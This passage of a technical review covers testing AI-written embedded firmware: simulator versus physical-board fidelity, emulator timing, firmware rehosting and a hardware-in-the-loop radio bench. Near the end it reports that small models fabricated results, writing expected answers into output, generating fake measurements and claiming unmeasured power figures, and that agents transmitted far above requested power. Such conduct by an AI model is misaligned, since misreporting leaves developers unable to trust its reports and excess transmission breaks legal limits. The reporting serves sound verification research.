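### What each safeguard can miss

The most direct remedy is to take expected results from the requirements and datasheets. A tester who reads the TMP36 datasheet correctly will expect 25 and catch the missing offset. A simulator makes this easier because the test can set the temperature to 25 °C and expect the display to show 25, so the test needs no formula. The peripheral model then contains the formula, and a mistake there would have the same effect as a wrong expected value.

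Hiding the code from whoever writes the test prevents copying, but it doesn't prevent a shared misunderstanding. The same model may write the program in one session and the test in another, and confuse the TMP36 with the LM35 both times. A reviewer from a second model family is less likely to make the same mistake. Still, models from different companies learn from many of the same tutorials, so their mistakes aren't fully independent.

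If a reference program passes the test, the test can be passed. If the reference program is also correct, the test is neither invalid nor fault-enforcing, since a correct program would fail either kind. But if the reference program also lacks the offset, it will pass the test that expects 75 and make that test appear valid.

How much a reference adds depends on where it comes from. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed reference program as the most independent, followed by a comparison of existing programs, and then agreement among several programs by the same model. They base this ranking on reasoning, not measured error rates. For the thermometer, a driver library that people have used with real sensors for years is better evidence than three new programs by one model. Zhao and colleagues also have a person run the reference program on a physical board and compare its behaviour with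 the description.

A test can also check properties that any correct program must have. For the TMP36, an extra 10 millivolts must raise the reading by one degree. The faulty program passes this test because a missing offset shifts every reading equally. Readings must also stay within the sensor's rated range of −40 to 125 °C. The faulty program fails this check only when the true temperature is above 75 °C, so a test at room temperature won't find the fault. The tester doesn't need to know the exact answer to check a property, but each property rules out only some wrong answers.

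The rule that every hidden check must trace back to a stated requirement mainly protects against unfair tests. In the tank task, a check that the pump is off after 1100 ms of silence traces back to the 1000 ms limit. No requirement says the pump must respond within 5 ms, so a tester who checks for that has to delete the check or add the deadline to the description. Tracing from requirements to checks also shows which requirements have no test. But a check can trace back to the right requirement and still expect the wrong value, as when the thermometer test expects 75 for the requirement "show the temperature in degrees Celsius".

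None of these safeguards can settle what an ambiguous requirement means. For the tank, it is unclear whether the pump should restart at a level of 55 after a malformed message. Separate authors can expose the ambiguity if they derive different expected results from the same sentence, which then needs rewriting. But if they both choose the same reading and it isn't the one the customer intended, the tests won't reveal the mistake.

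Konstantinou and colleagues found in 2026 that even vague descriptions were a better basis for tests than faulty code. On one set of short Python exercises, tests written from deliberately vague descriptions detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from both the full description and the code. But the purpose of a beginner's exercise is easy to guess, whereas nobody can guess what the owner of a particular tank wants the pump to do.

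A wrong requirement is harder still to detect. Suppose the task description states that the sensor puts out 10 millivolts per degree but leaves out the offset. A program that follows the description shows 75, and a test that follows it expects 75. A separate test author, a second model and a reference program may all give the same answer, and the test can be traced to a stated requirement. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the description with the datasheet or put a thermometer next to the real sensor.

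## Where simulated and physical hardware disagree

Most of the results so far come from simulated hardware. If the simulator models a chip or a sensor incorrectly, broken firmware can pass even a well-written test. Running the same program on a physical board is the obvious way to find such errors, although tests on boards can be misleading too.

### Sixty programs on real boards

Zhao and colleagues compared their simulator, EmbedGym, with four kinds of board. They sampled 30 tasks and picked two programs for each, one that had passed in simulation and one that had failed. They wired the real circuits, including a keypad lock, a water-level display and a Wi-Fi station with several sensors, and flashed all 60 programs onto the boards.

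| Chip | Emulator | Passed in simulation and worked on the board | Failed in simulation and failed on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P | avr8js | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| ATmega2560 | avr8js | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| ESP32-S3 | QEMU | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| nRF52840 | Renode | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The verdicts agreed for 59 of the 60 programs, or 98.3%. Someone deciding whether to trust a pass needs only the 30 programs that passed. All of them worked, so the best estimate of the false acceptance share, with the board as the better verdict, is zero. But 30 is a small number. The zero-failure bound described earlier gives

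(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.095

At one-sided 95% confidence, up to about 9.5% of passing programs could therefore fail on a board. At that rate, about 400 of the roughly 4,260 programs that passed at the highest feedback level would fail. Only ten of the passes came from each emulator, and ten successes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

The calculation treats the 30 programs as a random sample of all passing programs, which isn't quite right. A task was included only if it also had a failing program, so the sample leaves out any task that every agent solved. This probably made the comparison a little harder than average for the simulator.

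The test results from the boards may also be less exact than those from the simulator. The paper describes the wiring and flashing, but not how anyone changed the inputs or timed the outputs. If a person watched the display, a response 50 ms late would have looked fine.

### The compass clone

The one disagreement involved the HMC5883L, a sensor that measures the magnetic field along three axes. A compass that lies flat needs only x and y for its heading, and a program written by GPT-6 Luna read only those two. According to the datasheet, the sensor locks its output registers until the program has read all three axes. EmbedGym's simulated sensor does the same, so the heading froze at its first value and the program failed in simulation.

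The sensor on the physical board was a compatible clone that doesn't enforce the lock, so the heading kept updating and the faulty program appeared to work.

This counts as a simulator error in the table, but the simulator's result was more useful, because the program would fail with a sensor that follows the datasheet. A developer who had tested only on this board would have accepted the program and might have discovered the lock after switching suppliers. The opposite can also happen, when firmware that follows the datasheet exactly fails on a clone because of a quirk that isn't in the datasheet.

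### Programs developed against the simulator

The agents used EmbedGym while writing the 60 programs, and EmbedGym also determined whether the programs passed. The hidden tests stop an agent from fitting its program to particular test values, but the agent can still fit it to an error in the simulator.

Suppose a real temperature sensor starts in sleep mode and needs a wake-up command, but its simulated version starts awake. An agent that has only the datasheet may well send the command, but one that can also run the simulator may try a program without it, see a sensible temperature and submit that program. The hidden test uses the same simulated sensor, so the program passes but gets no useful readings from the real one.

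The comparison with real boards addresses this concern because the 30 passing programs came from agents that could have exploited such errors. If the agents had often done so, some of the 30 should have failed on the boards, but the comparison can't rule out occasional cases. At the highest rate of such cases compatible with the sample, 90.5% of passing programs would work on a board. Since 89.1% of all programs passed, only about 80.6% of all programs would work. That is barely more than the 79.9% that passed when agents had only a compiler, so the board tests alone can't show that the simulator led to better firmware on real hardware.

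That reading is probably too pessimistic. Many of the faults that agents repaired with the simulator's help were reversed thresholds and wrong register bits, which would be faults on any hardware. A person had also run each task's reference program on a physical board, so the simulator was probably right about the functions those programs used. The risk is greater for a program that operates a component differently from the reference program.

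A more direct check would compare passing programs from agents that had the simulator with passing programs from agents that didn't. If programs from agents with the simulator failed on boards more often, the likely reason would be that those agents had fitted their code to the simulator. Zhao and colleagues could not make this comparison because they sampled only programs by agents with the simulator.

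### Noise, bounce and other things that models omit

García-Carrasco and colleagues used text messages in place of sensors and pumps in their tests, and plan to move to physical devices. They write that only real hardware can fully expose effects such as sensor jitter, communication delays and start-up transients (brief disturbances after power-on). A detailed peripheral model captures more than text messages do, but it usually imitates an ideal component on an ideal power supply.

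A change in supply voltage can cause errors in temperatures read from a TMP36 thermometer. At 25 °C the sensor puts out 0.75 volts regardless of the supply, but the Arduino Mega's converter normally measures voltages relative to the board's own supply. If that supply drops from 5 to 4.7 volts, the reading rises from 153 to 163. A program that assumes 5 volts converts 163 to 29.6 °C, nearly five degrees too high. A larger drop, for example when a motor starts, can reset the chip.

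Electrical noise can change how a program behaves near a threshold. Suppose a fan should run above 30 °C. On the same board, a reading of 163 means 29.6 °C and 164 means 30.1 °C. A simulated sensor set to 30 °C gives the same reading every time, so the fan stays on or stays off. On a real board, a few millivolts of noise can make the reading alternate between 163 and 164, and the fan switches on and off with it. Separate thresholds for switching on and off would prevent this, as they do for the tank's pump.

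Contact bounce can also make simulated and physical hardware disagree. If a simulated button changes its pin exactly once per press, code that counts presses without debouncing passes in simulation but counts some presses two or three times on a real board.

Components of the same type also differ. In the light-sensor circuit described earlier, a light-dependent resistor of 2.5 kΩ in bright light put 1 volt on the pin. Another resistor of the same type might have 3.5 kΩ in the same light, which gives 1.3 volts. If the program treats anything above 1.2 volts as dark, it turns on the night lamp in daylight with the second resistor but not the first.

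A tester can add most of these effects to a simulation by varying the circuit's resistor values, adding random noise to a sensor's voltage, or scripting a button press as several quick changes within five milliseconds. But the tester has to think of each effect and choose realistic values, whereas a physical board already has some noise and bounce. A test on one physical board, however, covers only that board's resistor values, which differ slightly on other boards.

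Start-up faults can also go unnoticed, partly because EmbedGym's tests skip the time before the application starts. Simulated sensors can hide these faults too. Many physical sensors need a few milliseconds after power-on before they respond, so if the simulated sensor responds immediately, a program that doesn't wait will pass.

### What QEMU and Renode guarantee about time

An emulator's virtual clock makes tests repeatable, but repeatable times aren't necessarily the times of the real chip.

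QEMU can keep time by following the host computer's clock or by counting the instructions it has executed, according to KVM Forum's *From time to time* (2025), the summary of a conference talk. In the counting mode, each instruction moves the virtual clock forward by an amount that is either fixed or adjusted by QEMU to keep up with real time. QEMU's *TCG Instruction Counting*, part of its developer manual, states that this is not cycle-accurate emulation, because QEMU doesn't try to reproduce how long an instruction takes on real hardware. The mode does ensure that a timer expires at exactly the right instruction count.

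Users can change how much virtual time each instruction takes, and this can change whether a test passes. OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips, documents a setting *N* that makes each instruction take 2ᴺ nanoseconds. Its default is 6, or 64 nanoseconds, so a function of 1,000 instructions takes 64 microseconds and misses a 50-microsecond deadline. With a value of 5, the same function takes 32 microseconds and passes. According to OpenTitan's documentation, such a change can help firmware pass tight timing checks but makes timing less accurate overall.

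Renode's clock also counts instructions. Renode guarantees that simulated boards stay synchronised to within one quantum, but its documentation on time contains no guarantee about how long particular instructions take.

The number of clock cycles an instruction takes on a real chip depends on the instruction, memory delays and competition for the processor's internal resources, as Intel's *Understanding Simulator Timing* explains. Intel's simulator, Simics, models none of these by default and normally executes one instruction per clock cycle.

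Suppose a calculation on the nRF52840 executes 640,000 instructions and has to finish within 8 ms. At Renode's default rate of 100 million instructions per second, it takes 6.4 ms and passes. The real processor runs at 64 MHz and executes at most about one instruction per cycle, so it needs at least 10 ms and misses the deadline. Setting Renode to the right average rate would fix this example, but not one in which the program spends most of its time on slow instructions.

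Much of a firmware's timing doesn't depend on instruction speed. If the tank controller measures its 1000 ms timeout with a hardware timer, the emulated timer and the test share the same virtual clock, so the test can detect a timeout that lasts 1500 ms instead. Instruction speed matters for long calculations and for programs that create short delays with empty loops, which some use to send bits to a sensor. For this kind of code, avr8js should be the most accurate of EmbedGym's three emulators, since it counts clock cycles and the simple AVR processor has no cache, which would make memory delays unpredictable.

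Zhao and colleagues list EmbedGym's timing resolution as better than 0.1 ms. This is how precisely a test can schedule an action on the virtual clock, not how closely the emulated chips match the speed of real ones.

### A worst case of 8.6 milliseconds

Abtahi and Azim, whose fuzzing pipeline runs GPT-4's firmware in QEMU, report a worst-case execution time of 8.6 ms and jitter of 195 microseconds. Neither number describes the timing of a finished device, though both could be read that way.

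Engineers normally use "worst-case execution time" for the longest a task can take, with any input and in any state of the hardware. Abtahi and Azim define it as the longest run they timed, and they don't state how many runs there were. The true worst case can be much longer. Their jitter of 195 microseconds is the standard deviation of the run times, so individual runs can differ from the mean by far more than that.

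The pipeline takes its times from a FreeRTOS function that counts whole ticks of the operating system's clock. A tick is often 1 ms, and with that setting a single run could be timed at 8 or 9 ms but not 8.6. The paper gives times for five versions of the pipeline, all to a tenth of a millisecond, but doesn't give the tick length. Either the tick was unusually short or the figures are averages of some kind.

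It also doesn't say which of QEMU's two clocks was used. If QEMU followed the host computer's clock, the jitter includes delays caused by other programs on that computer. If QEMU advanced its clock by a fixed amount for each instruction, the jitter reflects differences in how many instructions each run executed and leaves out the delays inside a real processor.

The change between versions is somewhat more informative. Without the specialised agents, the longest run took 12.8 ms and the jitter was 345 microseconds, so the final code may well do less work per run. That doesn't show it would meet a 10 ms deadline on a chip. Abtahi and Azim acknowledge that virtual environments can't fully capture the timing of real devices, and plan to test on STM32 and ESP32 boards. On a board, the firmware can raise a pin when a task starts and lower it when the task ends, and an instrument can measure the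 length of the pulse.

### Rehosting

Security researchers have worked on emulator fidelity for years because they want to look for vulnerabilities in products without connecting each one to a test bench. To do this, they run a device's existing firmware in an emulator on another computer, which they call rehosting.

Attempts to run real firmware on simulated hardware often fail. In *SoK*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2026) reviewed 24 rehosting and analysis tools and tried the applicable ones on 4,571 real firmware files for ARM Cortex-M chips, the family that includes the nRF52840. About 35% of the files (1,580) could be fuzzed by at least one tool. Even then, the tests reached only 10% of the code on average and produced many false crashes. Earlier studies had mostly used small collections of demo programs, often the same ones, so their results were weak evidence about other firmware.

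Generated firmware avoids part of this problem. The researchers started from bare binary files, so they had to work out where in memory each program belonged and where it began. A developer who has just compiled the program already knows this. Imitating the peripherals remains difficult in both cases.

Many rehosting tools avoid datasheets and infer from the firmware what each peripheral should return. According to *What Your Firmware Tells You Is Not How You Should Emulate It* (2022), such tools consider the emulation successful as long as the peripheral meets the firmware's expectations. That may be good enough for finding crashes, but it is the wrong way to check whether generated code works, because the expected result comes from the code being tested. If the firmware waits for the wrong status bit, a model inferred from the firmware may set that bit, and the program continues despite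 the error.

Other tools replace whole functions that access the hardware with simpler ones. *FlexEmu* (2025) criticises this approach for low fidelity, since the program can then follow paths that are impossible on a real device. With generated firmware, the tool may also replace the driver that the model wrote and the test was supposed to check.

Radio shows how much a faithful model has to get right. Wang, Hofhammer and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Peripheral Modeling for Faithful Firmware Rehosting*, describe what happens when a Bluetooth chip receives a packet:

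1. A timer starts the radio directly, without any instruction from the processor.
2. The radio recognises the start of a packet, sets a flag in a register and triggers an interrupt. The firmware notes that reception has begun.
3. The radio's circuits copy the packet into memory without the processor's help, which engineers call direct memory access, or DMA.
4. The radio sets a second flag and triggers another interrupt. The firmware processes the packet only if it has already noted the start.

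Many emulators trigger interrupts at random or at regular intervals and choose the register values separately. Firmware that is receiving a packet may then get interrupts in the wrong order or read old data instead of the packet. It drops the packet or crashes in a way that would never happen on the device.

Wang and colleagues instead write rules from the chip's reference manual, each with an event, a condition and an action. On 18 Bluetooth programs, their system, Bluezz, reached more than 2.6 times as much code as earlier systems and found five previously unknown vulnerabilities, all in code that runs only after two devices have connected. Adapting the rules to a program for milling machines on another chip family took about four hours of manual work. On that program, Bluezz reached about as much code as the best existing tool, so more faithful simulation seems to help mainly when several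 peripherals depend on each other.

### Checking boards by hand

Researchers tested generated code on physical hardware before they built elaborate simulators for it. In 2023, Englhardt and colleagues tested code from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 this way in *Exploring and Characterizing Large Language Models for Embedded System Development and Debugging*. According to Abtahi and Azim's summary, repeated refinement made the code more correct, but it remained weak at handling memory and operating peripherals.

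Li and colleagues tested 42 tasks on three physical boards and saw two failures that no simulator is likely to show. With notes by human experts and five attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all but one task on ESP-IDF and one on Zephyr.

The ESP-IDF task used a 5-volt clock module on a 3.3-volt board, which made the system unstable. Li and colleagues conclude that firmware alone can't solve this. They also report that they included each task only after a reference program had worked on its board. Both can be true if the fault is intermittent, in which case one successful run doesn't show that the circuit is sound. A simulator that models only the bytes exchanged with the clock module would not reproduce the fault.

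The Zephyr task used a rotary encoder, a knob that reports its movement through two signals. Both switch on and off as the knob turns, one slightly before the other, and the program tells the direction by which one changes first. Manufacturers differ on which signal leads when the knob turns clockwise, so a program can be right for one encoder and reversed for another. The task description didn't specify which convention to follow. A simulated encoder has to follow one, and programs that follow the other will fail.

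The board rejected programs that might be correct in both cases, and the compass clone accepted a faulty one. So even a physical board is an imperfect second check for estimating *m* and *f*.

Physical testing also takes a lot of labour. Li and colleagues needed about 100 hours for 1,890 runs. At that pace, one run of each of the 14,352 programs that Zhao and colleagues graded in simulation would take about 760 hours, or 19 weeks of full-time work. This estimate excludes the trial runs that agents made before finishing their programs.

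Li and colleagues criticised QEMU and Wokwi for their limited peripherals and incomplete timing, so they argued for testing on boards. EmbedGym instead adds better peripherals to the emulators. Its hidden tests could also run on boards, without a person checking each result, if a physical bench accepted the same commands for setting inputs and reading outputs. Someone would still have to build equipment that can warm a sensor to 31 °C or press a button on time.

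### A radio bench that agents can control

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the firmware runs on a physical board connected to automated equipment. Shah, Sara and colleagues built a test bench of this kind for radio links in October 2026 (*LoopHIL*). Testing one device alone cannot show that a radio link works, because the transmitter and receiver have to agree on frequency, timing and packet format.

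The harder tasks use backscatter, a very low-power way to send data. A small device called a tag doesn't generate its own radio wave. It switches its antenna on and off, which changes how the antenna reflects a steady wave (the carrier) from another transmitter. The bench consists of:

| Equipment | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Software-defined radio | transmits the carrier |
| Second software-defined radio | records the signal and measures its spectrum |
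| MSP430 microcontroller with a switched antenna | acts as the tag |
| TI CC1310 | receives packets as a commercial product would |
| Logic analyser | times the pin that switches the antenna |
| Energy meter | measures the microcontroller's power |

An agent first writes a specification with the frequency, power, bit rate and packet format. The system checks and locks it so the agent can't make the target easier later. The agent then writes the firmware, flashes it and operates the bench through a fixed set of tools. The tools return measurements such as carrier frequency or bit errors instead of long lists of raw samples, which language models handle badly.

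A series of checks then takes its own measurements in a fixed order, because some depend on others, and stops at the first failure. The tag's signal appears at a certain offset from the carrier's frequency, so the checks measure that offset from the carrier's actual frequency. This keeps a carrier at the wrong frequency from counting as a fault in the tag. The system reports which device is at fault, the measured value and a suggested fix.

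Before any command reaches a device, code calculates the command's transmit power, frequency and duty cycle, and blocks it if any of these exceeds the legal limits. This check was needed because agents working without LoopHIL transmitted at up to about 19 decibels above the requested power, or roughly 80 times as much. For the tag, the calculation relies on parameters that the firmware declares, so if a bug makes the firmware switch the antenna at a different rate, only a later measurement can reveal it.

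Six models attempted four tasks, once with LoopHIL and once without it. The table shows how many of the six completed each task:

| Task | Without LoopHIL | With LoopHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit a plain carrier | 4 | 5 |
| Send packets between two radios | 5 | 5 |
| Send packets from the tag | 3 | 4 |
| Send packets from the tag to the CC1310 | 1 | 5 |
| All 24 runs | 13 (54%) | 19 (79%) |

The share of models that completed the hardest task rose from 17% without LoopHIL to 83% with it. The sample is small, with one run per model and condition, but no model failed a task with LoopHIL that it completed without it. If LoopHIL made no difference, all six changes in outcome would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

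Shah and colleagues write in their abstract that putting hardware in the loop raised the completion rate. But the agents without LoopHIL also had the hardware connected and could control it from the command line. They lacked LoopHIL's tools, expert notes and ordered checks. The experiment therefore shows that agents do better with this support than with hardware access alone, but it doesn't measure the value of physical hardware itself. On the hardest task, much of the gain came from a tool that spared agents from configuring the CC1310 from scratch.

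Once such a bench exists, testing is fast. With LoopHIL, the median run used the devices for about half a minute, and nobody had to watch. But the bench can run only one test at a time, while a simulator can run as many at once as the available computers can handle.

### Success that the hardware didn't support

For each run, Shah and colleagues verified the agent's report with a separate check, which decoded the recorded signal again and confirmed that the recording came from the radio. For the hardest task, the check also compared the agent's log of received packets with the output of the CC1310.

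In seven of the 24 runs without LoopHIL, the agent reported results that met every requirement but failed this check. All seven came from the two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Some wrote the expected answer directly into the results, some reported values that no measurement could have produced, and some generated the "measurement" in software. The two small models reported success in all eight of their runs without LoopHIL, but only one of those reports was true.

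A developer who trusted the agents would have accepted 20 runs, of which 7 (35%) were unsupported. With LoopHIL, 4 of the 23 accepted runs (17%) were unsupported, and these also came from the small models. LoopHIL is supposed to let an agent report success only after all of its checks have passed, but agents still reported success in these four runs, so the separate verdict was still necessary.

Access to instruments didn't always help either. Shah and colleagues made the logic analyser available and repeated the task of sending packets from the tag. One agent without LoopHIL saw that the tag's processor wasn't running and blamed the wiring.

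### Why the receiver could still reject the packets

A tag that passes all of LoopHIL's ordered checks may still not work with the CC1310, a commercial receiver. The checks record the tag's signal with a software-defined radio and decode it in software that tolerates larger timing errors than the CC1310 does.

On the hardest task, the tag sends 100,000 bits per second, so each bit should last 10 microseconds. If the tag's timer is half a percent slow, each bit lasts 10.05 microseconds. After 100 bits the error adds up to 5 microseconds, or half a bit, and a receiver that kept to the nominal rate would be reading at the boundary between two bits. Real receivers can correct for some drift, but the CC1310 can correct for less than the software decoder can. Shah and colleagues give a half-percent error as an example of a fault that compiles, runs without reporting an error and makes the receiver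 reject the packets.

The checks also follow the agent's own specification, which includes the packet format. If the agent chooses a format that the CC1310 can't read, the tag may pass the checks while the receiver gets nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore decide separately whether a task is complete. On the hardest task, the CC1310 itself has to receive 500 packets with a valid checksum, and no more than 1% of the bits may be wrong.

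The difference between the decoders mattered most when agents also had to reduce the tag's power consumption. With this extra goal, the number of models that completed the hardest task with LoopHIL fell from five to one, partly because the agents had to do the extra work within the same time limit. Each change to save power could also shift the tag's timing by an amount that the checks accepted but the CC1310 didn't.

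Agents measured the power in six runs and reduced it in five of them, by 19% to 96%, mostly by letting the processor sleep between packets. In three other runs, the agents reported power figures they had never measured. In one run, an agent used DMA to send the packets with less work for the processor, but the CC1310 stopped receiving them. Because the CC1310 was on the bench, the agent saw the failure and undid the change.
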